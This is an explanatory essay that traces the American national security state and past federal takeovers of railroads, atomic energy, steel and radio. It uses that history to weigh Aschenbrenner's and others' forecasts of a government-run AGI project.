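# The national security state and government takeover of advanced AI

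## What "national security state" means and where the idea came from

The national security state is the permanent American system of defense, intelligence and secrecy that developed around the National Security Act of 1947. The United States built it to deal with the atomic bomb. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the essay series "Situational Awareness" that this system would take over the development of the most advanced AI before the end of the decade.

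People who debate a government takeover of advanced AI often conflate whether it will happen, what form it would take, and whether it would be good. Someone can fear a takeover they think is likely, or want one but expect Washington to handle it badly. The answers also depend on what "national security state" means, and the phrase is newer than most people assume.

### From "national defense" to "national security"

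Before the 1930s, Americans spoke of "national defense", meaning keeping invaders off American soil. Historians call this older outlook "free security". Two oceans provided most of the country's protection, so it could get by with a small army and light taxes. The people it fought in its wars across North America had no such security. Even Woodrow Wilson, who took the country into the First World War, conceded in private that a victorious Germany would be unable to threaten the United States for many years, according to Reason's *How 'National Security' Came Unmoored From Americans' Actual Security* (2025).

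The phrase "national security" was once rare in American politics. Sitting presidents used it in public only four times between 1918 and 1931, according to a count by the historian Andrew Preston cited in Defense One's *How ‘National Security’ Took Over America*. The 283-page Smoot-Hawley tariff law, which Congress passed during the Depression, did not mention defense. The first Trump administration, by contrast, called Canadian steel a national security threat.

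Edward Mead Earle, a historian at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, helped popularize the phrase "national security". Speaking in New York in 1940, he told an audience of academics, officers and journalists that "defense" was misleading because it suggested waiting for the enemy to arrive, when air power gave the advantage to whoever struck first. He preferred "security". A month later, Franklin Roosevelt told radio listeners that they were hearing a talk on national security, not a fireside chat on war. Unlike defense against a particular attack, the pursuit of security has no clear end, because it also covers attacks that nobody has yet planned. Earle had watched Germany and Japan subordinate everything, even the birth rate, to preparation for war, and he regarded the German example with admiration as well as fear.

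In *Total Defense* (2025), Preston traces the phrase's rise in this period to the New Deal. In Preston's account, the Depression taught Roosevelt's officials to treat misfortune as a risk that government could plan for and insure against, and the Social Security Act of 1935 put that lesson into law. In 1937 Roosevelt applied the same reasoning to foreign policy in a Chicago speech that likened aggression to a contagious disease that should be quarantined. By 1942 the administration had come to regard even distant and hypothetical dangers as unacceptable. After the war, George Marshall and his allies promoted aid to Europe as insurance against the Soviet Union.

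The book tells a good story, but it explains the vocabulary better than the outcome. The New Republic's review of it, *Why America Got a Warfare State, Not a Welfare State*, points out that many countries built welfare states without acquiring an ideology of national security. Roosevelt also spent years failing to win support for a war footing. Pearl Harbor settled the argument, and the old doctrine of free security would also have called for fighting back. In a rival account, the historian Peter Roady argues that Roosevelt meant "security" to include economic security for everyone, and that business groups, above all the National Association of Manufacturers, campaigned to narrow it to military matters. *How to Tell a National Security Story* (Case, 2025) compares the two books and notes that Roady leaves unclear how much the manufacturers influenced Congress.

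The size of the armed forces suggests that both the idea and the shock mattered. The United States had barely 300,000 people in uniform in 1939 and more than a million by the time it entered the war, so there was substantial growth before Pearl Harbor. By 1945 it had 12 million. Both also mattered for institutional reform. Officials had tried for years to unify the armed forces without success, partly because of anti-statism, the American distrust of central government power. Mabee (2010), in *Historical Institutionalism and Foreign Policy Analysis*, argues that it took Pearl Harbor and the experience of the war, reinforced by the growing Soviet threat, to turn the desire for reform into results.

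### What Congress created in 1947 and 1949

Truman signed the National Security Act on July 26, 1947. *The National Security Act of 1947* (U.S. Congress, 1947) mostly sets out who reports to whom. Congress amended it in 1949, after two years in which the new Secretary of Defense oversaw three services that kept their own executive departments and every power not expressly given to the Secretary.

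| Body | Job under the 1947 Act | Limits, and changes in 1949 |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Council | Advises the president on fitting domestic, foreign and military policy together | Lost the three service secretaries and gained the vice president |
| Central Intelligence Agency | Evaluates and circulates intelligence from across the government, and takes on other intelligence duties at the Council's direction | Has no police, subpoena or internal-security powers |
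| National Security Resources Board | Advises the president on mobilizing industry, labor and raw materials | Advises only |
| Secretary of Defense | Heads the military establishment, sets general policy and supervises the budget | Must be a civilian, ten years out of active service as an officer; gained fuller authority over the services, a deputy and three assistant secretaries |
| Army, Navy and Air Force departments | Run the services, with the Air Force now separate from the Army | Became military departments inside a new Department of Defense |
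| War Council | Advises the Secretary of Defense on broad policy | The Secretary has the power of decision |
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | Prepare strategic and logistic plans and advise the president | Have a joint staff of at most 100 officers; gained a chairman without a vote |
| Munitions Board | Plans the military side of industrial mobilization and ranks procurement programs | Has a civilian chairman |
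| Research and Development Board | Draws up one program of military research and advises on scientific trends | Has a civilian chairman |

The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the amendments adds that ten days after Truman signed them, a separate reorganization plan moved the National Security Council and the Resources Board into the Executive Office of the President. Power was moving toward the Secretary of Defense and the White House, but Congress continued to limit it. The policy clause of the 1949 law, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 216*, rules out a single chief of staff over the armed forces and an armed forces general staff. In his signing statement (Truman Library, 1949), Truman praised the law as a whole but called the new rules on who could sit on the National Security Council a backward step.

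In the 1947 text, Congress gave three of these bodies work on industry or science, all of it planning, advising and coordinating. Nothing in their duties lets them seize a factory or give a private firm orders, which matters for the argument about AI. Any power the government has to compel companies comes from elsewhere.

The 1947 Act also doesn't define "national security", although its section on definitions explains "function" and "budget program". Walter Lippmann proposed in 1943 that a nation is secure when it can avoid war without sacrificing its legitimate interests, and can protect them by war if challenged. According to the encyclopedia article *National Security*, the political scientist Arnold Wolfers replied in 1952 that replacing "national interest" with "national security interest" made nothing clearer. Donohue (2011), in *Limits of National Security*, ties the term to preserving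 the country's political and constitutional structures, which is narrower than how officials tend to use it. In practice, the term can cover whatever a president can persuade others to fear, and it could be extended to AI without amending the Act.

### Lasswell's garrison state

Before the Act existed, the political scientist Harold Lasswell described a much darker possibility. In his 1941 article *The Garrison State*, he asked whether the world was heading for states in which "specialists on violence" would hold more power than anyone else. Businessmen, as specialists on bargaining, dominated the societies Lasswell knew. Power might now pass to soldiers, perhaps by way of states run by party propagandists or party organizers. Great powers had temporarily given their militaries enormous authority in emergencies, but a permanent military state with modern technology would be new.

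Lasswell's argument centers on air war. Bombers put people at home in as much danger as troops at the front, which he called the "socialization of danger". In his account, once everyone is a target, the morale of the whole population becomes a military matter, and the people who direct the fighting have to concern themselves with all of social life. They narrow income gaps, because people who share the danger will resent large differences in reward. They also declare a duty to work and abolish unemployment, though mostly in name. Anyone who refuses a job is breaking military discipline, and compulsory labor falls on unskilled workers and suspected opponents of the elite.

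Because fighting power depends on production, the officers ruling such a state would have to learn to supervise technical work, handle personnel and manage public relations, which would make them unlike generals of the old type. Lasswell saw a paradox in this, since soldiers would spend more time on the skills of civilian managers as the state became more militarized.

Politics would stay democratic in language but not in substance. Rival parties would disappear, and elections, which help people form and express opinions, would give way to plebiscites that only invite them to agree. Any surviving assembly would meet briefly each year to hear ceremonial speeches and ratify what the leadership had already decided. The economy would run more evenly than under businessmen, whose booms and slumps Lasswell judged harshly, but the rulers would hold back consumer goods and use war scares to keep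 people willing to go without. Lasswell thought that if war never came, the scares would lose their effect and the rulers would feel the need for some bloodletting.

Lasswell expected scientists and engineers to keep technical progress going inside the garrison state, though that progress would be directed at war. Dictatorship, bureaucracy and constant danger all push toward drill and ceremony. But a modern military state would still need a very large body of specialists whose job is to find new ways to use nature, and who can show by fairly impersonal tests that a proposal improves fighting power.

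Lasswell called the garrison state a "developmental construct", meaning a picture of a probable future, disciplined by study of the past. He explicitly said it was not a "dogmatic forecast", a distinction that people who cite the article often miss. A construct joins many trends into a whole that one can reason about, rather than extending one trend at a time, such as population or output. In his view, a rational person holds several such pictures at once and gives each a probability. If the garrison state is a real possibility, scholars who care about democracy should decide now what to study first, such as how a society can civilianize its specialists on violence. Friends of democracy should try to delay it and, if they can't, save what values they can inside it.

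The garrison state picture was mostly wrong as a prediction about the United States. Elections, rival parties and Congress all survived the Cold War. The political scientist Aaron Friedberg has asked why, and Petersen (2003), in *Lecture 2*, summarizes the answer by saying that the country became a contract state, not a garrison state. The picture was useful as a construct, since half a century later Friedberg was still working on the question it raised. Aschenbrenner's scenario should be treated the same way. It is one picture among several and needs a probability, but it is useful even to people who think it unlikely.

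### Yergin's national security state

The term in its present sense owes much to the historian Daniel Yergin's *Shattered peace: The origins of the Cold War and the national security state* (1977). Yergin tied the growth of that state to a set of beliefs about the Soviet Union and contrasted two schools of thought.

The Riga axioms are named after the Latvian port where American diplomats, including George Kennan and Charles Bohlen, gathered information on Soviet Russia before the United States recognized it in 1933. According to these axioms, Soviet foreign policy followed directly from Marxist-Leninist ideology. The Soviet Union was therefore a revolutionary state bent on world domination, which could not be a partner and with which coexistence would not last. Roosevelt held the Yalta axioms, according to which Stalin was a realist who would press every advantage but could be bargained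 with.

The Yalta view lost out after 1945, when, according to a review of the book in the quarterly VQR, the Riga veterans rebuilt an anti-Soviet consensus inside the executive branch. Truman took that consensus to Congress and the public in his speech of March 12, 1947, and widened the enemy from the Soviet Union to communism everywhere. The National Security Act followed four months later. The reviewer cautions that historians know far more about American attitudes than about Soviet intentions, so nobody can say with confidence how wrong the Riga axioms were. Aschenbrenner's forecast also depends on a judgment about a rival, in this case China, and there too we know far more about American attitudes than about the rival's intentions.

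Later scholars apply Yergin's label to institutions. Mabee, citing Yergin and the historian Michael Hogan, counts the National Security Council and the Department of Defense as key parts of the national security state. So the term refers to a set of offices and a doctrine about threats. "Garrison state" is broader and describes a whole society, including its wages, its schooling and how it picks its rulers. A country can have the offices and the doctrine and still vote its presidents out, as Americans have done several times since 1947. Predicting that the national security state will run AI is therefore different from predicting a garrison state, although anyone who fears a garrison state has reason to watch for national security control of AI.

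### Securitization, nationalization and four kinds of control

Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival, so that measures outside normal politics seem justified. The idea comes from Ole Wæver and other scholars in Copenhagen, who stress that the claim has no effect until an audience accepts it. Roosevelt's quarantine speech is a fair example of a claim that most of its audience took another four years to accept.

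Nationalization means that the state takes ownership of a company or industry. Many things that are securitized, or treated as security matters, stay private. Defense One mentions a case in which a government committee decided that Chinese ownership of the dating app Grindr was a national security risk. The committee objected to the foreign owner, and nobody suggested nationalizing the app.

It helps to ask which of four things a government controls. With AI they look like this:

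- **Information:** who may see the research, and the weights, meaning the numbers that make up a trained model.
- **Use:** who may run the model, and for what.
- **Release:** whether and when the developer may sell or publish it.
- **Ownership:** who holds the company, its models and its data centers.

Ownership, control over information and release, and control over use are separable. A government can own a laboratory and publish everything it discovers. Without owning anything, it can order that a private discovery stay secret or demand first use of a model it never paid to develop. A security agency that wants to keep a technology from a rival cares mostly about information and release, while one that wants to fight with the technology cares about use. Ownership would give the government all of these powers, but it also brings payrolls, lawsuits and the job of keeping talented people from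 quitting, so officials have reasons to try less burdensome methods. Writers on AI policy use the term "soft nationalization" for growing government control over a frontier lab (a company that develops the most capable models) that stays in private hands. Contracts, rules, access and pressure can all contribute to that control, but they are not equally binding. A company can leave a contract if it is willing to lose the money, but it breaks the law if it ignores a statute.

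## The historical record: how far the American state took over industry and technology

The Cold War was the longest test of the national security state. For four decades, American officials believed the country might have to fight a nuclear war, and they had new institutions to prepare for one. The government took complete control of one technology but left most others in private hands, though it paid for much of the work. This suggests that fear of a rival is not enough by itself to make Washington take over industry and technology.

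### The fight over budgets, conscription, science and secrecy

Hogan (1998), in *A Cross of Iron*, began with the congressional debates over the Marshall Plan, the American program of aid to postwar Europe, in which speakers on both sides feared that bad policy could push the country toward a garrison state. Hogan then traced that fear through the fights over manpower, military science, the defense budget and the unification of the armed forces. In each, a new ideology of permanent preparedness conflicted with an older political culture that valued balanced budgets, low taxes and civilian rule.

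The older culture won surprisingly often. In October 1945 Truman asked Congress to require a year of military training from young men. Congress never put the plan into effect, and in 1948 it restored a selective draft instead. Truman held military spending down until the Korean War. In the spring of 1950 the administration's planners wrote NSC-68, a secret paper calling for a large buildup, but Truman had not agreed to pay for it when North Korea invaded the South that June. After the invasion, the military budget grew to $53 billion in 1953, up from $14 billion in 1949, according to the historians quoted in Legal History Blog's *How Cold War Matters to War Powers* (2012).

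The government's role in science and its secrecy powers grew less steadily. Truman vetoed a bill to create a national science foundation in 1947 because it put public money beyond the president's control. By the time he signed a revised version in 1950, the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission were already major funders of university physics. In 1951 Truman extended the military's system for classifying documents to civilian agencies. Newspaper editors protested, and in 1953 Eisenhower reduced the number of agencies that could classify documents.

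In Hogan's account, Truman and Eisenhower tried to reconcile the older values with the new ideology. The result was a decentralized contract state, in which the government paid private firms and universities to do much of the work. In the review essay *The Early Cold War and American Political Development*, Grossman (2002) notes that Hogan stops well short of calling this a garrison state. But Hogan also lists drawbacks, in a passage quoted in the Claremont Review of Books: less federal money for housing and education, military influence in civilian affairs, a more imperial presidency, and taxes higher than most people wanted.

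Grossman thinks Hogan's evidence supports a darker conclusion, and calls postwar America a "civic garrison". Congress and Truman created agencies with wide discretion and little political supervision, and the CIA and FBI often treated domestic and foreign threats as the same. Officials also used money to extend their reach. According to Grossman's figures from declassified records, the government gave major media networks $14.7 million and important social-science research foundations $39.9 million in 1952, measured in 1998 dollars. The Federal Civil Defense Administration, which prepared the public for nuclear war, worked with universities and the advertising industry to manage Americans' fear of the bomb.

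But Grossman also finds little sign that undemocratic political activity became institutionalized. A country with free elections and an opposition press is far from the garrison state Lasswell described, so the label is less useful than the examples. They show something close to soft nationalization, decades before anyone applied the term to AI.

### The stronger state that Friedberg says the government didn't build

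*In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (Friedberg 2000) asks why the American state did not grow more. In Europe, the need to fight wars had pushed rulers to build strong states with tax systems, bureaucracies and professional armies. The United States had been safe without a large military effort, so it had skipped most of this. It faced the same pressure in full only after 1945, and its political system and beliefs were designed to resist that pressure.

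Friedberg studies how five "mechanisms" that the government used to turn the country's resources into military power formed between 1945 and about 1961. Officials used two to extract money and manpower, and the other three to direct resources into arms production, military research and defense-supporting industries. For each, Friedberg compares the outcome with alternatives that would have made the state stronger and that had serious support and a real chance of adoption at the time. The Washington Examiner's *Fortress America*, by the historian Victor Davis Hanson, and a review in the Claremont Review of Books describe many of these alternatives and outcomes.

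| Mechanism | Stronger-state option | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Higher taxes and economic controls | Defense stayed mostly below 10 percent of national product in the 1950s and 1960s, and Washington cut taxes as often as it raised them |
| Manpower | Military training for all young men | The draft took 6 percent of eligible young men in 1953 and under 0.5 percent in 1960; it ended in 1973 |
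| Arms production | Weapons from government arsenals and navy yards | The government bought a larger share from private suppliers than ever before, including the M-16 rifle and the Pershing missile |
| Military research | Centralized public control of technology | Universities and private laboratories competed for contracts |
| Supporting industries | Central planning, tariffs, subsidies and the dispersal of factories | Local resistance defeated the large dispersal plans, and high protective tariffs were rare |

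Friedberg explains these outcomes mainly by institutions and ideology. The separation of powers gave opponents of a stronger state many places to block it, above all in Congress. Interest groups used anti-statist ideas to attack their opponents, because a politician called a "statist", fairly or not, was at a disadvantage in the early Cold War. Senior officials also believed these ideas themselves, which is the most interesting part of the argument because national leaders elsewhere have usually been eager to build up the state. Hanson gives the example of Charles Wilson and Rowland Hughes, two Eisenhower officials who kept shelving proposals for government intervention in arms production and industry.

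Friedberg acknowledges that not all the anti-statists were admirable. Many southern Democrats who wanted a weaker federal government were also racists, and some of the midwestern Republicans who wanted a smaller defense budget were isolationists. He thinks the results for the United States and its allies might have been catastrophic if the most determined anti-statists had won.

Friedberg's method, however, will always make the actual government look restrained, because in every case the main alternatives he considers would have meant a more intrusive one. A weaker state also had supporters, including some Republicans who wanted to demobilize almost as fully as the country had after its earlier wars. Compared with what they wanted, or with the government of 1930, the state that emerged was very large. Friedberg concedes the growth and calls the usual story incomplete rather than wrong. Much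 of his apparent disagreement with Hogan depends on the choice of baseline.

Some of the numbers are also weaker evidence than they look. The Korean War ended in 1953, so draft calls would have fallen afterwards whatever Americans thought about state power. Military spending of ten percent of national product is high for a country that had spent less than 2 percent for most of the 1930s. Hanson also mentions the objection that a firm is only partly private if it depends on government research contracts and employs retired officers to sell to their old colleagues. Still, such a firm could turn down a contract, unlike a government arsenal. The evidence on arms and research is strongest, because in both cases the government chose to buy from others when it had its own facilities or could have built them.

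Friedberg also claims that restraint helped the United States outlast the Soviet Union by protecting its economy and keeping the public willing to pay. That is plausible, but it rests on one contest between two countries that differed in almost every way. The Claremont reviewer raises the opposite possibility, that more American pressure in the 1940s and 1950s might have ended the Cold War much sooner.

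Surveillance falls largely outside the five mechanisms, and Friedberg says his book is not mainly about the effects of mobilization on politics or law. Lieberman (2025), in *The State, War-Making & Democratization in the United States*, describes how Nixon, after the Pentagon Papers leaked in 1971, set up a White House unit known as the Plumbers to stop leaks and damage political enemies with the tools of the national security state. Its members considered firebombing the Brookings Institution, a Washington research center. So the United States avoided a state-run arms industry but still had a president who turned security powers against domestic opponents. A government that left AI companies in private hands could abuse its access to their models in the same way.

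### Did nuclear weapons make a strong state unnecessary?

The political scientist Stephen Krasner offered a different explanation in 1978. Nuclear weapons were so destructive that the United States could deter attack without mobilizing all of society. Friedberg quotes his line that they made it possible to have the world's most formidable military force "even with a weak government". On this view, anti-statism explains little, because nuclear weapons had removed the need for a garrison state.

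Friedberg replies that the bomb left several courses of action open. Some had influential backers and considerable logic behind them, and would have required far more effort from society and a far stronger state. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons and responded very differently.

The Soviet comparison is the weakest part of the reply, because Stalin ran a command economy for two decades before the first Soviet bomb test in 1949, and nobody would expect the bomb to have made the Soviet state smaller. The rejected American options are better evidence, since they show that people who understood nuclear weapons still thought the country needed universal training or dispersed factories. But the two explanations are compatible, since nuclear weapons could have made a limited state sufficient for defense while anti-statism made Americans choose it. If that is right, anti-statism might not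 have held against a rival that the country could deter only through full mobilization. Krasner's explanation also makes the contract state a less reassuring precedent, because the weapon that allowed the rest of government to stay small came out of the most complete state monopoly in American history.

### Fitch's test of the garrison state

Lasswell later revised the garrison state hypothesis to say that the state would keep many outward forms of democracy while effective power moved to an elite of military officers and militarized civilians. This version is much harder to refute, since continued elections no longer count against it.

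In *The Garrison State in America*, Fitch (1985) assumed that a garrison state can arise only if the public and its leaders have high expectations of violence and a clear enemy, though these conditions are not sufficient. To measure them, Fitch studied the annual messages that presidents had sent to Congress since 1946, along with opinion polls from the same decades. Fitch found that the United States had been in a new cold war since 1977, with a strong sense of threat, frequent references to aggression and violence, and heavy emphasis on the Soviet Union as the enemy. Fitch thought this period might be more dangerous than the first cold war because Americans no longer agreed about foreign policy after Vietnam, and that division might make imposing a garrison state more tempting.

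The high levels of perceived threat that Fitch found don't settle whether the hypothesis is right, because a country can be frightened for years without handing power to its officers. If presidents had stopped talking about enemies, that could have counted strongly against the hypothesis, since a condition for the garrison state would have been missing. State of the Union messages are also meant to persuade, and neither they nor opinion polls show who makes decisions in the Pentagon. The Soviet Union dissolved six years after the article appeared, and no garrison state had emerged by then. Counting alarmed speeches about China and AI would have the same limits today.

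### The railroads, 1917 to 1920

Hogan and Friedberg describe what the government built over many years. Outright takeovers show more directly what happens when officials decide a private industry or new technology is too important to leave alone.

In late 1917 loaded freight cars jammed the yards and ports of the East. The railroads had tried to coordinate on their own, but they were rivals, and antitrust law made pooling traffic risky. Woodrow Wilson took possession of them on December 28 under a clause in the August 1916 Army appropriations law that let the president take over transportation systems in wartime. TBPN Digest's *A short history of US nationalization* (2026) notes that Congress had already given the president power over railroads and telegraph lines in 1862. Wilson put the Treasury secretary, William McAdoo, in charge of the railroads.

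In March 1918, Congress set detailed terms for federal control of the railroads. The government controlled their use, but the owners kept title and received compensation based on their average operating income over three earlier years. The government had to return the lines within 21 months of the formal end of the war. In 1919 the Supreme Court upheld federal control of rates, even on traffic within a single state, as an exercise of the war power.

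After the armistice, McAdoo asked Congress for five more years of federal control of the railroads, and the rail unions campaigned for permanent public ownership. Congress refused both. The railroads went back to their owners on March 1, 1920, after losses that cost the Treasury more than a billion dollars. The law that returned them gave federal regulators greater power over rates than before.

### Atomic energy, 1939 to 1954

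In October 1939, Roosevelt learned from a letter signed by Albert Einstein that an atomic bomb might be possible, and he appointed a small committee. The government first funded the work early in 1940, with $6,000. For two years it remained a modest research program, mostly in universities. In 1941 British scientists reported that a bomb was feasible, and in October Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, to speed up the work. On December 6, the day before Pearl Harbor, the American scientists learned of the decision to make an all-out effort. The Army took over construction in 1942, and by the end of the war the project had cost about $2 billion.

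Roosevelt had no statute on atomic energy, so the Manhattan Project relied on wartime executive powers and on money that Congress appropriated without most members knowing what it was for. The government also had no atomic industry to seize. TBPN Digest correctly describes the project as a new government-run industrial program and not the takeover of an existing company, though people use it as shorthand for nationalization. Private companies did much of the work under contract. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs and a fee of one dollar, and the University of California ran Los Alamos.

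The monopoly became law when Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946. Scientists had campaigned against an earlier bill because it gave the military too large a role, and Congress chose a civilian Atomic Energy Commission instead. The act gave the commission ownership of all fissionable material and nearly all the plants that could produce it. It also barred patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for producing that material. Information about weapons, fissionable material and atomic power automatically became "restricted data", whoever had produced it. Anyone who disclosed it with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

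The government took all four kinds of control in peacetime and set no date for giving them back. Even then, it relied on contractors. General Electric replaced DuPont at Hanford in 1946, and the university stayed at Los Alamos.

Eisenhower wanted civilian atomic power, and companies wanted to build reactors. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private firms own reactors under a federal license and seek patents on civilian inventions. The government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964, when Congress allowed private ownership, and weapons remained a state monopoly.

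### The steel mills, 1952

In the spring of 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea, the steelworkers' union was about to strike. A federal board had recommended a raise, but the companies would not pay it unless the government let them increase prices. On April 8, hours before the strike was due to begin, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the company presidents to keep running them for the United States.

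Truman based the order on the president's general powers under the Constitution and as commander in chief, not on a statute. Congress had provided another way to handle strikes in the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which allowed a court to delay a strike for 80 days, but had declined to add a power of seizure to that law. The Defense Production Act of 1950 allowed property to be taken in some cases, but the government admitted that it had not met the law's conditions.

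The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Roosevelt or Truman had appointed all nine justices. Hugo Black's opinion for the Court held that the seizure was an act of lawmaking, which the Constitution leaves to Congress. Lawyers now cite Robert Jackson's concurrence more often than Black's opinion. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. He placed the steel seizure in the last group. The government gave the mills back at once, and the workers struck for 53 days.

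*Youngstown* limited presidents less than its fame suggests. In August 1950 Truman had used the 1916 law to put the railroads under nominal Army control during another labor dispute. The Army returned them only in May 1952, while the justices were considering the steel case. Legal History Blog argues that a more important shift toward executive power was under way during the litigation, as military spending soared and the Cold War became a global campaign. Since the decision, a president who wants to seize an industry has needed a law that authorizes it, though an old and obscure one is sometimes enough.

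### Why the atomic monopoly lasted

Congress authorized the railroad takeover in advance and wrote the atomic monopoly into law, but Truman seized the steel mills without congressional authorization.

Ownership was probably a large part of why the government returned the railroads but kept atomic energy, a difference the statutes can't explain. The railroads had shareholders, managers and customers who expected them to return to private hands, and Congress promised this within months of the seizure. In 1946 nobody had a private atomic business to reclaim. Companies later began to want one, and within a decade Congress had opened the civilian part of the field. The threat also lasted longer in the atomic case. Wilson's emergency ended with the war, but by 1946 officials were already worrying about a Soviet bomb. Handing over a plutonium plant would also have risked revealing secrets to an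 enemy, a problem that didn't arise with the railroads.

All of these explanations fit, and three cases are too few to show which is right. The atomic program differed from the railroads in its ownership, its secrecy, its purpose and how long the danger lasted, and any of these differences could have decided the outcome. Other episodes complicate the pattern. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress replaced private airport screening contractors with a federal agency, the Transportation Security Administration, which still exists more than two decades later. TBPN Digest counts this as a nationalization for national security, and the industry had private owners. Roosevelt's wartime seizures of meatpacking and petroleum plants often arose from labor disputes, so they are weak evidence of whether a government would keep a technology it feared.

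Radio may be a better comparison for AI than any of the three, since private companies had developed it before the military wanted control. The Navy took over commercial wireless stations when the United States entered the First World War in 1917. After the armistice, Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels asked Congress to make government control permanent. Congress refused, and the stations went back to private operators in 1920. The Navy had encouraged General Electric to set up RCA, an American company that would keep the technology out of British control.

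## The forecasts: why the government might take over AGI, and why it might not

Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the government to take control of advanced AI, as it did with atomic energy, rather than leave it mostly to private companies, as with radio, at least until the danger passes. He argued this in June 2024 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of "Situational Awareness". The chapter covers both AGI, meaning AI that matches people across cognitive work, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds them.

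### Aschenbrenner's argument

The chapter reads like a manifesto, but it contains an argument with five premises:

1. Private labs will build AGI around 2027 or 2028, and superintelligence will follow soon after.
2. Superintelligence will decide military conflicts, and a lead of a few months may be enough.
3. Officials in Washington will come to believe this before superintelligence arrives.
4. Startups are unfit to guard, control or command such a technology.
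5. A government that believes all this will take charge of the work.

Aschenbrenner concludes that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He calls it The Project.

Aschenbrenner supports the third premise mainly with the example of Covid. In early March 2020 the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP. He expects officials to start taking AI seriously just as late and as suddenly, perhaps after an AI helps novices make a biological weapon or after someone discovers Chinese spies inside the leading labs. Covid is good evidence of how fast the government can act, but weaker evidence that it would take ownership of AI, because it paid drug companies for vaccines and left the companies in private hands.

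Aschenbrenner gives five reasons why startups can't keep the work to themselves. The most basic is military. He thinks superintelligence will probably have made the entire American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and that the country will have to rebuild its forces within a few years while fending off superhuman hackers, stealthy drone swarms and engineered pathogens. He also worries about the chain of command, because a chief executive in sole charge of superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. The executive wouldn't need the staff's help, since AI would by then do most of their work. The Constitution, the courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained American military power, but he writes that the special governance structures of AI labs collapsed at their first test.

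The third reason is espionage, which Aschenbrenner thinks is almost enough by itself to settle the matter. Anyone who copies the weights of a superintelligent model has the superintelligence. He doubts that a private company can keep Chinese intelligence out once the weights become its main target. Government help would bring extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work inside secure facilities and less freedom to quit.

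His fourth reason is safety. Competition tempts labs to cut corners, and he thinks regulation is too slow for a year when the facts change every week. He imagines a leader deciding whether ambiguous warning signs in a new model justify delaying the next training run by three months, just as intelligence arrives that China has stolen the weights. The last reason is international stability. Aschenbrenner wants a government to hold the lead over authoritarian rivals, protect data centers from attack and stop superintelligence from spreading. Allies would join a pact like the secret Quebec Agreement on nuclear weapons between Roosevelt and Churchill. Other countries would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

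Aschenbrenner's five reasons all explain why the country would *need* a government project, although he says his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive". Governments often fail to do what they need to do, so the reasons support a forecast only if officials find them persuasive and can act on them. He is confident about this, although he also calls Washington dysfunctional and expects it to be late and clumsy. In the chapter, he says little about the kind of opponents who, in Friedberg's history, blocked one plan after another for a stronger state.

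He expects something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin rather than strict nationalization, though he allows that nationalization might happen. Cloud companies, AI labs and the government would form a joint venture, which the labs would join more or less "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). Congress would fund it, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials. Once the emergency passed, companies would sell civilian products, much as Boeing used its bomber technology to build the 707 airliner. In a footnote he says this arrangement would be unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction, since companies make parts of nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess an assembled one.

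Aschenbrenner attached dates to most of his predictions:

| Date | Prediction |
|---|---|
| 2025 or 2026 | AI brings big technology companies more than $100 billion a year and beats people with PhDs at raw problem-solving; some companies are worth $10 trillion |
| 2026 or 2027 | The mood in Washington turns somber, and officials ask whether they need an AGI Manhattan Project |
| Late 2026 to 2028 | The Project starts: a few hundred core researchers move to a secure location, and work begins on a trillion-dollar computing cluster |
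| 2027 or 2028 | Labs have models trained on clusters costing over $100 billion, and AI agents start to automate software engineering and other cognitive jobs widely |
| 2028 or 2029 | An "intelligence explosion" is under way, with AI rapidly improving AI |
| 2030 | Superintelligence exists |

Only the rows about Washington's mood and The Project test his claim about the government, and the window for The Project opened in late 2026, so it is too early to call that prediction wrong. It is also hard to say what would fulfill it. If a relationship with the government like Boeing's is enough, the forecast is fairly safe but not very surprising, because that is roughly the contract state that Hogan and Friedberg found in the Cold War. He also predicts that rival labs will merge, researchers will move to a secure site, and Congress will appropriate trillions for chips and power. These bolder details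 are better tests because they would be obvious if they happened.

### Plans for a national project

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essays, a government body endorsed the idea. Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to advise it on the security implications of trade with China. The commission published its *2024 Annual Report to Congress* on November 19, 2024, with 32 recommendations. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that the first was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, which the commission defined as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. The commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* had a chapter on what it called China's bid to control AI from chips to model weights.

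For *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI spent a year researching what such a project would involve. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals, former special forces operators and constitutional lawyers. They concluded that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. China may therefore benefit from an American breakthrough before American security agencies do, because those agencies can't legally spy on American companies. Harris and Harris want the government to secure the labs before speeding up research.

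Harris and Harris think the Energy Department would probably have to oversee a project, since it has experience with supercomputers, infrastructure and nonproliferation. But most of the energy, defense and security specialists they interviewed, including some inside the government, doubted that officials could run the work day to day. They therefore propose a partnership in which the labs build the models and the government supervises security, control of the AI and the chain of command. They also doubt that the government could pay for everything. The largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost 20 percent of federal discretionary spending. Under the proposal, investors would fund the models and profit from those that were safe to sell, while the government paid for security and oversight.

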